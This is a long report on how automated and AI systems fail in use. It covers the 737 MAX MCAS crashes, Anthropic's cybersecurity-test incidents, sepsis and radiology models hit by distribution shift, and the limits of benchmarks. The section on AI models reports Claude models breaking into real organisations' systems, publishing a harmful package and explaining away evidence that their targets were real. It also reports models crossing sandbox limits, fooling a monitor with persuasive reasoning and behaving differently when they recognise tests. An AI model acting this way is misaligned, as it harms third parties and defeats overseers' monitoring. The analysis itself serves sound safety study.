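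MCAS relied on a single sensor for the angle between the wings and the oncoming air, and its designers assumed that a high reading meant a high angle. On 29 October 2018, Lion Air flight 610 took off from Jakarta with a faulty sensor. A Florida repair shop had miscalibrated it during refurbishment, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Boeing Max design and pilot failures blamed for Lion Air crash* (2019). The aircraft's nose was at a normal angle, but MCAS repeatedly pushed it down, and the aircraft hit the Java Sea 13 minutes after take-off, killing all 189 people on board. Bad data from one sensor set off the same repeated dives on an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019, as WHYY's *Congressional inquiry faults Boeing and FAA failures* recounts. The two crashes killed 346 people.

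The software did what its designers had specified, so many people claimed that the automation had not failed. That is true only if the system excludes the sensor, the alerts and the pilots' controls, all of which passengers depend on.

MCAS could push the nose down with about twice the effect of a pilot pulling it up, and it moved the stabiliser faster than the pilots could with the electric switches on their control columns. It stopped after at most ten seconds but could start again five seconds later if the sensor reading was still high.

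Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' manuals and training, so the dives were an automation surprise for the Lion Air crew. The US House report on the crashes, quoted by World of Aviation, accused Boeing of "concealing the very existence of MCAS" from pilots. Boeing had also rejected an indicator light for MCAS, according to the House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report*. Another alert should have warned crews when the aircraft's two angle sensors disagreed, but it did not work on about 80% of the fleet, and the FAA learned of this only after the first crash.

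Boeing nevertheless assumed that crews who were largely unaware of MCAS would overcome any malfunction, according to Business Jet Traveler's summary of the House findings. The safety of the design depended on this assumption, which was an example of work as imagined.

By the time of the Ethiopian crash, Boeing had issued a procedure, which was to switch off the electric trim and move the stabiliser with a hand wheel. But the aircraft was flying so fast that the force of the air on the tail made the wheel too hard to turn. The only remaining option was to switch the electric trim back on, which also reactivated MCAS. The crew knew about the system but could not save the aircraft, because MCAS still had more authority over it than they did.

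Indonesia's investigators listed nine contributing factors in the Lion Air crash, including maintenance and the crew's errors as well as Boeing's design, according to Molloy's *Lion Air Flight 610* (2019). The House Transportation Committee put more weight on institutions, blaming faulty assumptions by engineers, a lack of transparency by managers and "grossly insufficient oversight" by the FAA in *After 18-Month Investigation, Chairs DeFazio and Larsen Release Final Committee Report* (2020). The majority party's staff wrote the House report, so a reader might suspect political bias, but the Indonesian investigators also identified the single sensor and the pilots' lack of guidance, according to the Associated Press' *Lion Air crash report points to Boeing, pilots, maintenance*.

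A sceptic could say that MCAS was simply badly designed. Engineers have long used several sensors where one might fail, and the FAA required MCAS to read two before the aircraft could return to service. Dekker and Woods object that this attitude treats each accident as a special case and leaves the general risk in place. They have a point, but in hindsight almost any accident with automation can look like a mismatch between model and world. The concept is more useful if it helps someone ask the right question beforehand. In 2015 a Boeing employee with delegated authority from the FAA did ask whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor, but Boeing kept the design.

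### AI models that treated the internet as a simulation

MCAS had no way to check whether its sensor was correct. A modern AI agent can inspect its surroundings, run checks and record what it is unsure of, so it ought to be less likely to take its inputs literally. Events in 2026 provided evidence on whether it is.

The AI company Anthropic tests the hacking skills of its Claude models before release. In a typical exercise, the model has to break into a computer in a fictional scenario and find a hidden piece of text. Anthropic told the models in its prompts that they had no internet access. But Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reported that a misunderstanding with the partner running the tests had left the environment online. In four incidents, covering seven test runs, models broke into the systems of real organisations. These models lacked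 the safeguards against cyberattacks that come with the released products.

Anthropic at first treated the incidents much like cases of automation following instructions literally. In *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026), the company judged them closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' alignment, meaning their tendency to act as their developers intend. The models had a false description of their situation and did what would have been right if it were true. A realistic target did not prove that anything was wrong, because test environments often contain realistic details.

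Anthropic withdrew this explanation in September, in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). The explanation had relied too much on the models' chains of thought, the reasoning that they write out as they work. After further experiments, the company found both biased reasoning, in which a model read the evidence in whatever way let it continue, and recklessness, a willingness to risk harm to finish the task.

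The most serious case involved Claude Mythos 5, which published a harmful software package in a public repository. The repository removed the package within an hour, but 15 outside systems had already installed it. Early in the run, the model had written that doing this on the real internet would be unacceptable. It then concluded that it was in a simulation and never seriously returned to the question.

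Anthropic's researchers tested whether the model could recognise the evidence by showing the responses it had received from its tools, one at a time, to separate copies of the same model. The copies judged 79% of the responses to be signs of a real system, but during the incident the model had clearly drawn that conclusion at only 1% of its actions. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because the researchers asked the copies a direct question while the original model was busy with a task. But failure to mention the subject doesn't fully explain the difference, because the original model described what it saw as part of the simulation at 72% of its actions.

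The researchers also edited the record of the run and let the model continue from there. When they added stronger signs that the situation was real just before the model committed to its plan, the share of runs in which it wrote that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it went ahead stayed at about 45%. Only an explicit statement that the host was live on the public internet stopped it from publishing the package by its original route, and even then it looked for a simulated way to publish in 22% of runs.

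The model's own recent activity seems to have mattered as much as the evidence. When the researchers inserted a reminder to touch only the systems named in the task, the model stopped at once in 90% of runs. When three of its own steps followed the reminder, the model stopped in only 40%.

The other models went wrong in different ways. An unreleased research model spent a long time testing whether the internet was real and concluded that it was inside a replica. It later recognised the name of a real company and ended its attack. Anthropic found this encouraging in July, but when the researchers reran that moment, the model backed off within ten steps in only 5.5% of runs. Claude Opus 4.7 identified its target as a real company but assumed it was part of the exercise. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 tried to give up after accidentally making its task impossible, but the command to do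 so did not work. It tried seven more times and meanwhile broke into a third party's machine.

### Does the old concept fit?

If a system's only fault is that it acts literally on the information it has, correcting that information should correct its actions. The experiments allow a rough comparison on this point.

| System | What it wrongly took for granted | Effect of better evidence |
|---|---|---|
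| MCAS | The sensor was right | None possible, since it read only one sensor |
| Claude Mythos 5 | The internet was simulated | Strong signs changed what it wrote but not what it did, while a flat statement stopped the original plan |
| Research model | The internet was a replica | It always backed off when researchers wrote into its reasoning that the target was real |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | The attack was authorised | Signs that the company was real had no effect, but a notice forbidding access cut its activity against the target from about 69% of runs to 23% |

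The old concept fits Opus 4.7 fairly well once its mistake is understood as one about permission rather than reality. It fits Mythos 5 badly because it explains how the incident began, with a false prompt and an open connection, but not why it went on for so long. A second sensor would have given MCAS information it lacked, whereas Mythos 5 already had the information and explained it away.

Two pieces of evidence weaken a possible defence of the concept, that Mythos 5 was taking its prompt literally. Anthropic had told it that there was no internet access and had set no limits on where it could search, and people generally want a model to treat its instructions as true. But some of its steps, such as looking for cryptocurrency to pay for a phone number, had little place in a hacking exercise. A false belief about being offline also cannot explain a separate incident, described in Anthropic's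 *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), in which the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access and the model still took unauthorised actions.

"Silent" also needs revising, because Mythos 5 wrote out its reasoning throughout. It was still wrong, and its hacking skills and open connection made it strong. When Anthropic later ran an automated monitor over the record, the monitor flagged only about 1% of the model's actions, because the model's talk of a simulation was persuasive. With the reasoning removed, the monitor flagged about 50%. Dekker and Woods want automation to show people more of what it is doing, but in this case the monitor did worse when it could see the model's reasoning.

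Engineers could give MCAS another sensor, and Anthropic could likewise seal its test environments and state which systems are off limits. But a tendency to explain away evidence comes from training, so fixing it means changing the training. Mythos 5's training left out some exercises that reward a model for accepting that a task is impossible, which Anthropic now considers a mistake. A version trained on more of these exercises averaged about 2.8 on a ten-point scale of biased reasoning, compared with 4.1 for the released model.

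Anthropic, which was investigating its own products, found no sign that the models had goals beyond their assigned tasks or had tried to hide what they did. It has agreed to give METR wide access for an independent inquiry. Anthropic thinks such recklessness is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody has asked for a cyberattack, but it also occurred in simulated programming work. On tasks that could not be finished without testing the limits of the model's enclosure, Mythos 5 tried to cross those limits in about 60% of runs, and its successor, Mythos 5.1, in none.

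After the incidents, Anthropic built a test that mixes signs of simulation with signs of reality and has no permitted solution, a combination it had not tested before. Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1. Both newer models did so only after writing, correctly this time, that their surroundings were simulated. Doyle's Catch applies to this test too, because a simulation cannot directly show what a model would do when it is convinced that the people it could harm are real.

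## Behaviour learned from data instead of written as a specification

After the 737 MAX crashes, investigators could point to the design decision that made MCAS depend on one sensor. Engineers had written down what the software should do, so others could read and question the requirement. A machine-learned model has no such requirement behind each decision. Its developer chooses examples, labels for them and a measure of error, and training fits the model to them. In a large neural network, the rule consists of millions or billions of numbers, few of which mean anything on their own.

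Rueß and Burton (2022) point out in *Safe AI* that safety certification requires a correct and complete specification before a system goes into operation. In their example of a car that brakes by itself in an emergency, an engineer can write that the car must brake for a pedestrian, but nobody can write down which patterns of pixels are pedestrians. Machine learning is used for this reason, and the behaviour it produces has no such specification.

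Labels partly make up for the lack of a written specification because they define what counts as a right answer, but they can be a poor match for what people want. Many models that predict sepsis learn from a label called Sepsis-3, which dates the onset of the condition from changes in a patient's records. *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment* reports a survey in which 153 clinicians read descriptions of eight real cases. On average, they would have started antibiotics 7.0 hours before the Sepsis-3 onset, so a model that matched this label perfectly could still identify sepsis too late.

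Without a requirement to check a model against, testers have to judge it by trying it on a sample of cases. If it makes no errors on *n* independent cases, they can be 95% confident that its true error rate is below about 3/*n*. Showing that a model fails less than once in 10,000 cases therefore takes about 30,000 cases without an error. *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (Adler and Klaes, 2022) compares the failure rates in industrial safety standards with those of machine learning. The strictest level allows one failure in 10,000 to 100,000 demands, while models for common classification tasks typically misclassify between one case in ten and one in a thousand. The comparison gives only a rough sense of the gap, because the standards apply that target only to random hardware faults.

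A reviewer can find a bad assumption in a written specification by reading it, though MCAS showed that a specification does not guarantee good behaviour. With a learned model, the reviewer has to find a case that exposes the assumption, and the test sample may not contain one.

### Error on the test and error in use

Let *P* be the distribution of cases in the test, meaning how often each kind of case occurs there, and let *Q* be the distribution in use. For a model *f* that gives the answer *f*(*x*) to a case *x* whose right answer is *y*:

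err_P(*f*) = probability that *f*(*x*) ≠ *y* when cases come from *P*

err_Q(*f*) = probability that *f*(*x*) ≠ *y* when cases come from *Q*

performance gap = err_Q(*f*) − err_P(*f*)

The expectation in this formula is the test result. A large random sample from *P* gives a good estimate of err_P, but no sample from *P*, however large, is enough to estimate err_Q unless the tester also knows how the two distributions are related.

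Suppose a model gets 2% of common cases and 30% of rare cases wrong. If rare cases make up 5% of the test, its test error is 0.95 × 2% + 0.05 × 30% = 3.4%. If they make up 25% of cases in practice, its error in practice is 0.75 × 2% + 0.25 × 30% = 9%. The gap is 5.6 percentage points, although the model's error rate on each kind of case is the same.

The model may also make more errors on the same kind of case. If the rare cases at the new site are harder and the model gets 40% of them wrong, its total error is 11.5%. Of the 8.1-point gap, 5.6 points come from the change in the mix of cases and 2.5 from the harder cases. A hospital that records errors by kind of case can measure the two effects separately and correct its forecast for a change in the mix without retraining the model.

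### Shift, shortcuts and underspecification

Distribution shift is a difference between the distribution of cases a model was trained or tested on (*P*) and the distribution of cases it is used on (*Q*). Using a pneumonia detector trained on adults' X-rays in a children's hospital would cause such a shift. The shift can make an otherwise sound model unreliable.

A model can also learn a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the training data but has little to do with the condition itself. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues documented a case in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (2018), which used 158,323 chest X-rays from three American hospital systems. About 34% of the X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York showed pneumonia, compared with 1.2% from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and 1.0% from a network in Indiana. The hospital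 system was therefore a good predictor of the diagnosis, and neural networks could identify the hospital system from an X-ray more than 99.9% of the time.

Zech and colleagues trained a model on X-rays from Mount Sinai and the NIH together. They measured its performance by the area under the curve (AUC), which is how often the model ranks a sick patient above a healthy one. Epic used the same measure for its sepsis model.

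| Test X-rays | AUC |
|---|---|
| Mount Sinai and NIH pooled | 0.931 |
| Mount Sinai alone | 0.805 |
| NIH alone | 0.733 |
| Indiana, which supplied no training data | 0.815 |
| Pooled, ranking patients only by their hospital | 0.861 |

It looks odd that the pooled score is higher than the score at either hospital. But in roughly 73% of the possible pairs in the pool, the sick patient is from Mount Sinai and the healthy one from the NIH, so a model can rank them correctly without looking at the lungs. The fall from 0.931 to 0.815 is thus mostly a correction of an inflated score, since the model did about as well in Indiana as at Mount Sinai. (Indiana had only 39 cases of pneumonia, so its figure is imprecise.)

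An experiment by Zech and colleagues supported this explanation. They built some training sets in which pneumonia was equally common at both hospitals and others in which it was about ten times as common at one as at the other. Models trained on the unequal sets scored better on new X-rays from the same two hospitals, but not on X-rays from Indiana.

Underspecification means that the training and test data do not determine which of several models the developer ends up with. The models get equal test scores and behave differently in use. Model A in this table is the one from the worked example:

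| | Error on common cases | Error on rare cases | Test error (5% rare) | Error in use (25% rare) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 2% | 30% | 3.4% | 9% |
| Model B | 3% | 11% | 3.4% | 5% |

A developer who sees only the test error has no reason to prefer B, and might choose A because it runs faster.

*An interpretable ultrasound-based deep learning system for early breast cancer* (2026) reports eight models with AUCs between 0.941 and 0.962 on the internal test but between 0.626 and 0.845 at one of two outside hospitals, a range about ten times as wide. Five radiologists also did worse on the outside cases. Their average AUC fell from 0.919 on the internal test to 0.751 and 0.670 on the two outside sets. The outside cases were therefore probably harder for everyone, so the models' lower average is weak evidence of a defect in them. The wider spread is better evidence of underspecification,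 although small samples would also widen it. Combining the eight models gave an AUC of about 0.81 at both outside hospitals, so a developer would not have to pick one without knowing which was best.

Distribution shift is a change in the cases, a shortcut is a fault in what the model learned, and underspecification is a weakness in the evidence for choosing one model over another. They often occur together. For example, a shortcut does no harm until a shift stops the feature it relies on from predicting the label. The distinction matters because the remedies differ. More X-rays from Mount Sinai and the NIH would not have helped Zech and colleagues' model, because the new X-rays would have contained the same shortcut.

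### The Epic sepsis model

University of Michigan researchers ran the 2021 test in which Epic's sepsis model scored 0.63 instead of the reported 0.76 to 0.83. They reviewed hospital stays between December 2018 and October 2019, during which the model had calculated a score every 15 minutes. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 stays (about 7%). At the hospital's alert threshold, the model missed 1,709 of those cases (67%) but raised alerts for 6,971 patients, about 12% of whom had sepsis. Only 183 of the sepsis patients it flagged had not received timely antibiotics, so it rarely alerted doctors to a case they were neglecting.

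How Epic labelled sepsis cases explains part of the gap. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Epic had used billing codes to decide who had sepsis and had dated its onset from the moment a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said Epic's analysis wasn't wrong and that the two sides disagreed about the definition. Both figures can be correct, but a hospital wants the tool to identify patients whose sepsis its clinicians have not yet recognised.

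Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, examined how much the model relied on what clinicians had already done. They used 77,582 stays at the same hospital and removed later predictions in steps:

| Predictions included | AUC |
|---|---|
| All, up to discharge | 0.87 |
| Only those before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 |
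| Only those before any sign of treatment, such as an order for a blood culture | 0.47 |

In the last row, the model did slightly worse than a coin toss. Kamran and colleagues call the problem label leakage, meaning that the inputs contain information about the answer. For example, the model can use an order for antibiotics to predict the label because the order shows that a doctor already suspects an infection. Some of the fall occurs simply because the model has fewer test results early in a stay.

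Distribution shift probably also contributed. Michigan Medicine's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes a comparison of nine hospitals, covering more than 800,000 patient encounters. The model did worse at hospitals where sepsis was more common and where more patients had cancer or several conditions at once, possibly because sepsis is harder to distinguish from other illness in very sick people.

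Epic disputed that these results settled the model's value. A spokesperson told Becker's Hospital Review that organisations using the same model with different workflows had published evidence of better outcomes for patients. This is possible, because an alert that tells a doctor nothing new might still prompt a nurse or pharmacist to act sooner, which AUC does not measure.

In 2022, Epic released a second version of its sepsis model, which hospitals can tune on their own patients' records. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) reports that 95 healthcare organisations with 731 hospitals were using it by August 2025, while more than 100 organisations still used the original. The researchers tested both versions on 227,091 encounters at four health systems. The original had AUCs of 0.65 to 0.84, and the new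 version did better at every site. The table gives the new version's results when each site set the alert threshold to catch 60% of the sepsis cases in the analysis.

| Health system | AUC | Alert threshold (0–100) | Share of flagged patients with sepsis | Sepsis cases left out of the analysis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 13% | 30% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 29 | 26% | 15% |
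| Emory Healthcare, Georgia | 0.90 | 37 | 25% | 10% |
| MetroHealth, Ohio | 0.92 | 35 | 20% | 20% |

Epic had reported 0.83 to 0.86 for the new version. Three of the four systems matched or beat that range and Michigan fell just short, so the gap between Epic's reported performance and performance in practice had almost closed.

The other columns are less reassuring. If Michigan had copied Emory's threshold, it would have caught fewer than 60% of its cases. Most alerts were still false, partly because sepsis is uncommon. The last column counts patients who met the criteria for sepsis within an hour of arriving and before a blood count was available. Epic advises against relying on scores from that period, so Wong and colleagues excluded these patients, but a hospital still has to treat them. Counting them as missed lowers the share of cases caught at Michigan from 60% to about 42%.

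Every site in the study had tuned the model first, so the results don't show how the model performs without tuning. The alerts may also have changed the labels, because when a doctor responds to an alert by ordering cultures and antibiotics, the patient is more likely to meet the definition of sepsis. Recorded sepsis did not become more common after the switch, which suggests that this effect was small.

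Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, avoided the problem by running the new version on 198,494 encounters in Massachusetts with its scores hidden from clinicians. The AUC was 0.85, 0.89 or 0.94, depending on which of three official definitions of sepsis they used. Under the Sepsis-3 definition, removing predictions made after the first order for blood cultures or antibiotics did not lower the AUC. The new version therefore seems to depend much less on the old shortcut. However, the AUC fell from 0.89 to 0.75 when they kept only predictions made before the first order for lactic acid, a blood test doctors use when they suspect sepsis.

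Their results also show how easy cases can raise a score. About 68% of the encounters were emergency visits that ended without admission, and very few of those patients had sepsis. Among patients admitted from the emergency department, the Sepsis-3 AUC was 0.75. A ward doctor who has read that the model scores 0.89 will therefore expect too much of it.

Neither study measured whether the new version saves lives.

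### Radiology models at outside hospitals

Tests of radiology models on patients from other hospitals, called external validation, show how common the gap is. *External Validation of Deep Learning Algorithms for Radiologic Diagnosis* (Yu, Mohajer and Eng, 2022) reviewed 86 algorithms from studies published between 2015 and early 2021. Of these, 70 (81%) performed worse on the external data. Performance fell by at least 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1 for 42 algorithms, including 21 for which it fell by at least 0.10.

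If outside hospitals made no difference, roughly half the algorithms would have done worse by chance, so 81% is good evidence of a real effect. An algorithm that falls from 0.95 to 0.90 may still help a radiologist, though, so the figure doesn't show that most of the algorithms were useless. Algorithms in general could do worse than those in the review, which covers only ones that somebody tested elsewhere. *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology* (Suleman, Mursaleen and colleagues, 2025) screened 318 more recent records and rejected 211 for having no external validation.

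Suleman and colleagues ended up with only six studies, in which the median fall in AUC was about 0.03. A small average fall can hide a large change in one kind of error. One model for detecting broken bones in the neck had a sensitivity of 85% on its internal test and 86% in a group of older patients elsewhere. But its specificity fell from 94% to 70%, so false alarms rose from 6 to 30 per 100 patients without a fracture.

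Reviews from 2026 differ on the trend. *Machine learning in neuroimaging for predicting H3K27M mutations in diffuse midline gliomas* (2026) reports a pooled AUC of 0.91 on internal tests and 0.88 on external ones for models that predict a mutation in brain tumours. The difference was not statistically significant, but it is the same size as Suleman and colleagues' median, so there may have been too little data to confirm it. In *Imaging-Based AI for Predicting Pathological Complete Response in Esophageal Cancer* (2026), internal scores rose slightly between 2019 and 2026 while external scores fell. Models may have become more closely fitted to the hospitals where they were developed, or researchers may have begun to choose harder external tests.

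### Does broader training data solve the problem?

Most of these models learned from the data of a few hospitals. A large general-purpose model learns from a vast range of text and images, so it should meet fewer unfamiliar cases. Its broader training data includes more of the rare cases in *Q*, which lowers its error on them.

In *Rethinking the Maturity of Artificial Intelligence in Safety-Critical Settings* (2021), Missy Cummings, an engineer who studies how people work with automation, doubted that more data would be enough. She gave the example of a road sign partly hidden by a branch. Engineers can collect pictures of hidden signs, but they have to collect more for each new sensor and condition. She also argued that machine learning could not use context to fill in what is missing, as a driver does with the sign. This second argument is now outdated because general-purpose models reason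 about context at length. For example, the models in Anthropic's hacking exercises wrote pages about whether their surroundings were real.

Recent medical evidence mostly supports the objection when it comes to average performance. Suleman and colleagues cite a study of 610,000 chest X-rays in which models trained across five institutions did better on outside data than models from single sites. In another study they reviewed, adding artificial images of multiple sclerosis lesions to the training data raised a model's AUC on external data from 0.836 to 0.933. *Service-Specific Heterogeneity in Sepsis Variable Significance and Machine Learning Model Performance* (2026) also found that sepsis scores based on fixed rules lost accuracy in some departments of a hospital, while machine-learned models kept more of theirs.

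Making a model larger seems to help less when its training data isn't broad. *Cross-Dataset Generalization in Phonocardiogram Murmur Classification* (2026) compared nine neural networks that detect heart murmurs. One with 30 million parameters did no better on the internal test than one with about a million, and scores on outside recordings differed sharply from the internal scores. Even the larger network is tiny compared with a general-purpose model, so this is only a weak test of the objection. The four health systems that tested Epic's new model tuned it on their own patients, which is the opposite of broad training. Tuning should narrow the difference between *P* and *Q*, but they had no untuned version for comparison, so their results don't show how much it helped.

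A lower average error does not make the remaining errors easier to predict. Yu and colleagues looked for study features associated with a larger or smaller drop in performance at outside hospitals but found none, so a buyer could not have used a study's design to tell which algorithms would lose 0.10. General-purpose models can be hard to predict too. Few people would have guessed that three of Claude Mythos 5's own steps would be enough to weaken a reminder to stay within its task, and knowing that the model was broadly trained would not have helped them.

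A model's failures can become harder to study as the model improves. If a model gets one case in ten wrong, a test of 1,000 cases will produce about 100 errors, which is enough to look for a pattern. If it gets one in 10,000 wrong, the same test has a 90% chance of producing none. A hospital network that then uses the model a million times should expect about 100 errors, and it will have to learn what those cases have in common from errors made on its own patients.

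## What test scores leave out

Most public evidence about general-purpose models comes from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with scoring rules that researchers use to compare AI systems. Nobody can test these models on everything people will ask of them, whereas a hospital can test a sepsis model on its own patients.

SWE-bench Verified, a well-known programming benchmark, is a typical example. Its 500 tasks come from open-source software projects. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, explains that the model receives a project's code as it was before someone fixed a problem, along with a description of the problem, and writes its own fix. A program then runs the tests that failed until the original programmer fixed the problem, to check that the model's fix works, and tests that passed all along, to check that it hasn't broken something else. The model solves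 a task if every test passes, and its score is the share of tasks it solves.

The people who run a benchmark choose the tasks, the tools the model may use, how much it may spend and what counts as success. The definition of success alone can make the result look much better or worse. On Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1*, which covers 122 professional tasks, the leading model, Gemini 4 Carbon, has a pass rate of 45.9% but a score of 77.4%, presumably because the score gives credit for partly finished work. The definition can also change the ranking, as Claude Opus 5.5 is slightly ahead of GPT-6 Astra on pass rate but slightly behind on score.

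Combining benchmarks into an index hides further differences between models. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that Astra scored 166 on Epoch's general index, compared with 164 for Claude Fable 5.1. On software engineering alone, Fable 5.1 led 167 to 164. A company choosing a programming model by the general index alone would have picked the weaker model for that work.

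### Why a good score can mislead

The evaluation gap between tests and real use exists partly because leading models have "jagged" abilities, as Bengio and colleagues put it in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. In early 2026, these models could answer International Mathematical Olympiad questions at gold-medal level but struggled to count the objects in a picture or recover from basic errors in a long task. Some of those weaknesses may since have gone, but success on a hard task still does not guarantee success on an easier one.

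Distribution shift and weak construct validity also contribute to the gap. Construct validity is how well a test measures the ability it is supposed to measure. A medical licensing exam has reasonable construct validity for human candidates, because someone who knows the answers has usually also spent years learning to talk to patients. A language model can learn the answers from text alone, so the same score is weaker evidence that it has the other skills a doctor needs.

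Work that takes people a long time isn't always hard for AI. Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that on the Remote Labor Index, a benchmark of real freelance projects, models did no worse on projects that had taken professionals longer. The models took minutes to finish some programming and digital art that would take a person hours, but they failed to transcribe music, which a skilled professional can do quickly. Ranking a benchmark's tasks by human working time may therefore be a poor guide to which ones a model can do.

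A score can also be too high because the test items or their answers were in the model's training data. The model may then remember an answer it could not have worked out. SWE-bench Verified is vulnerable to this because the original fixes are public. The Remote Labor Index keeps 230 of its 240 projects private for this reason, according to Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*.

Another check is to test the model on material too new for it to have seen much of. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe a check using the strategy game Slay the Spire, which people have discussed online for almost a decade. GPT-6 Astra won 17% of its games at the hardest difficulty, and 35% at the hardest difficulty of the sequel, which came out in 2026. Memory of the original therefore can't be the only reason for its success. But the sequel's hardest setting is easier, for people as well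 as for AI, so the comparison does not rule out some help from memory.

Mistakes in the test also distort scores. Epoch AI estimated that 5% to 10% of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, or 25 to 50 tasks, are wrong, ambiguous or impossible. Digital Applied (2026), a digital agency, listed a score of 95% for Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. A model with that score has failed only 25 tasks, about as many as Epoch AI's lowest estimate of faulty tasks. Small differences between the leading models on this benchmark are now almost meaningless, and a higher score might mean that a model reproduced the original fixes from its training data.

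### When the examiner is also a machine

Automatic scoring makes large benchmarks affordable, but it can miss poor quality. For the Remote Labor Index, the Center for AI Safety built an AI judge that opened the files and decided whether a client would accept the work. The center adjusted the judge until it accepted about 3% of the work from four earlier models, matching the rate of human evaluators, and then tried it on two newer models.

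| Model | Work that people accepted | Work that the AI judge accepted |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 17.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 18.8% |

The judge had worked well on the old models' mistakes, but the new models made different ones. In one project, a client wanted realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 built a crude 3D model of the room, then made an attractive picture with an image generator, without using the 3D model. To notice this, a judge has to inspect the 3D model in the right software, and AI agents, including the judge and the models it was marking, are still poor at operating such software.

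It still put the models in nearly the right order, with a rank correlation of 0.90, where 1 is a perfect match. A researcher could use it to tell which of two models is better, but not how much freelance work either can do.

Models now recognise tests more often, as Bengio and colleagues warn, and they may behave differently when they do. Suppose that a model breaks a safety rule in 10% of the cases it takes to be real, and never when it thinks it is being tested. If it recognises 90% of the test cases, testers will measure a violation rate of 1%. If a later version recognises 99% of them, the measured rate will fall to 0.1%, and the model will seem ten times safer although its behaviour in use is the same. (Claude Mythos 5 made the opposite mistake when it took real companies' computers for a simulation.)

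Distribution shift cannot explain this kind of error, because the test cases could be identical to real ones except for the sign that reveals they are tests. Adding more test cases would not help if they all carried the same sign.

### What an average hides

Even a valid test with no leaks and perfect marking can leave out how consistently a system performs. Two agents could each succeed in 80% of their runs on a benchmark, but one might have an independent 80% chance of success on every run of every task, while the other always succeeds on the same 80% of tasks and always fails on the rest. The table shows what happens when each agent attempts a randomly chosen task eight times.

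| | Failures scattered at random | Failures always on the same tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Average success rate | 80% | 80% |
| All eight runs succeed | 0.8⁸ ≈ 17% | 80% |
| At least one run succeeds | more than 99.9% | 80% |

Which agent is better depends on whether someone can recognise a failure. A programmer with a good set of tests can run the agent with scattered failures several times and keep a version that works. A customer who asks a chatbot for a refund gets only one run. That customer would be better off with the other agent if the company had learned which requests that agent cannot handle and sent those to a person.

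In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues measured such differences in real agents. Engineers often use "reliability" to mean how consistently a system does what it is required to do. Rabanser and colleagues use the word more broadly, and took their four dimensions of reliability from practice in aviation, nuclear power, car manufacturing and process control.

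| Dimension | Question | How they measured it |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Does the agent behave the same way each time? | Ran every task five times and compared the results, the actions and the resources used |
| Robustness | Does it still work when conditions change a little? | Reworded the instructions, changed data formats and made tools fail at random |
| Predictability | Does its confidence show when it is right? | Asked the agent to rate its own confidence after each task |
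| Safety | How often does it break rules, and how badly? | Had a language model look for violations and grade their severity |

Rabanser and colleagues divided these into twelve metrics and tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The models ranged from GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku, released in early 2024, to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, released in 2026. They used two benchmarks, GAIA and τ-bench. GAIA has 165 tasks that involve browsing the web, handling files and reasoning in several steps. In τ-bench, an agent deals with simulated airline customers. They used only 26 of its 50 airline tasks because earlier researchers had found errors in the other 24.

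Reliability rose more slowly than accuracy. Over 24 months of releases, the overall reliability score, which averages consistency, robustness and predictability, improved moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. Rabanser and colleagues left safety out of the average because an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and does something catastrophic the other 1% would look almost perfect.

Most agents coped well when a tool failed or a data format changed, but some did noticeably worse when the same instruction was worded differently. The newest models broke fewer rules, and the most common violation was charging or refunding the wrong amount.

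Newer models also became better calibrated, meaning that their stated confidence more closely matched how often they succeeded. An agent that succeeds on 80% of tasks and reports 80% confidence every time is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help a user decide which answers to check. For that, the agent needs to be more confident when it is right than when it is wrong. By that measure, recent models had improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the newest did worse than their predecessors.

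The way Rabanser and colleagues define consistency may explain part of the slow progress. If *p* is the share of runs in which an agent succeeds at a task, its consistency on that task is:

consistency = (2*p* − 1)²

An agent that fails all five runs gets the same consistency score as one that passes all five, the maximum of 1. If a newer model passes four of the five, it scores 0.36, although most users would prefer it to one that fails every time. This may be one reason smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest another reason, which is that larger models can solve a problem in more ways and so vary more between runs. Neither reason explains why agents did worse on reworded instructions, or why their confidence on GAIA did not become more informative.

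The study also used only two benchmarks, with one way of connecting the models to their tools on each. The trends could differ on other work.

A sceptic might reply that models will become reliable without separate work once they are accurate enough, since an agent that never fails is perfectly consistent. Some results on later models support this. Mantell and Stewart report that GPT-6 Astra won 98% of its games of Slay the Spire at the basic difficulty. Six months earlier, the best models had struggled to win at that difficulty at all. If GPT-6 Astra's losses are independent, it would win eight games in a row about 85% of the time.

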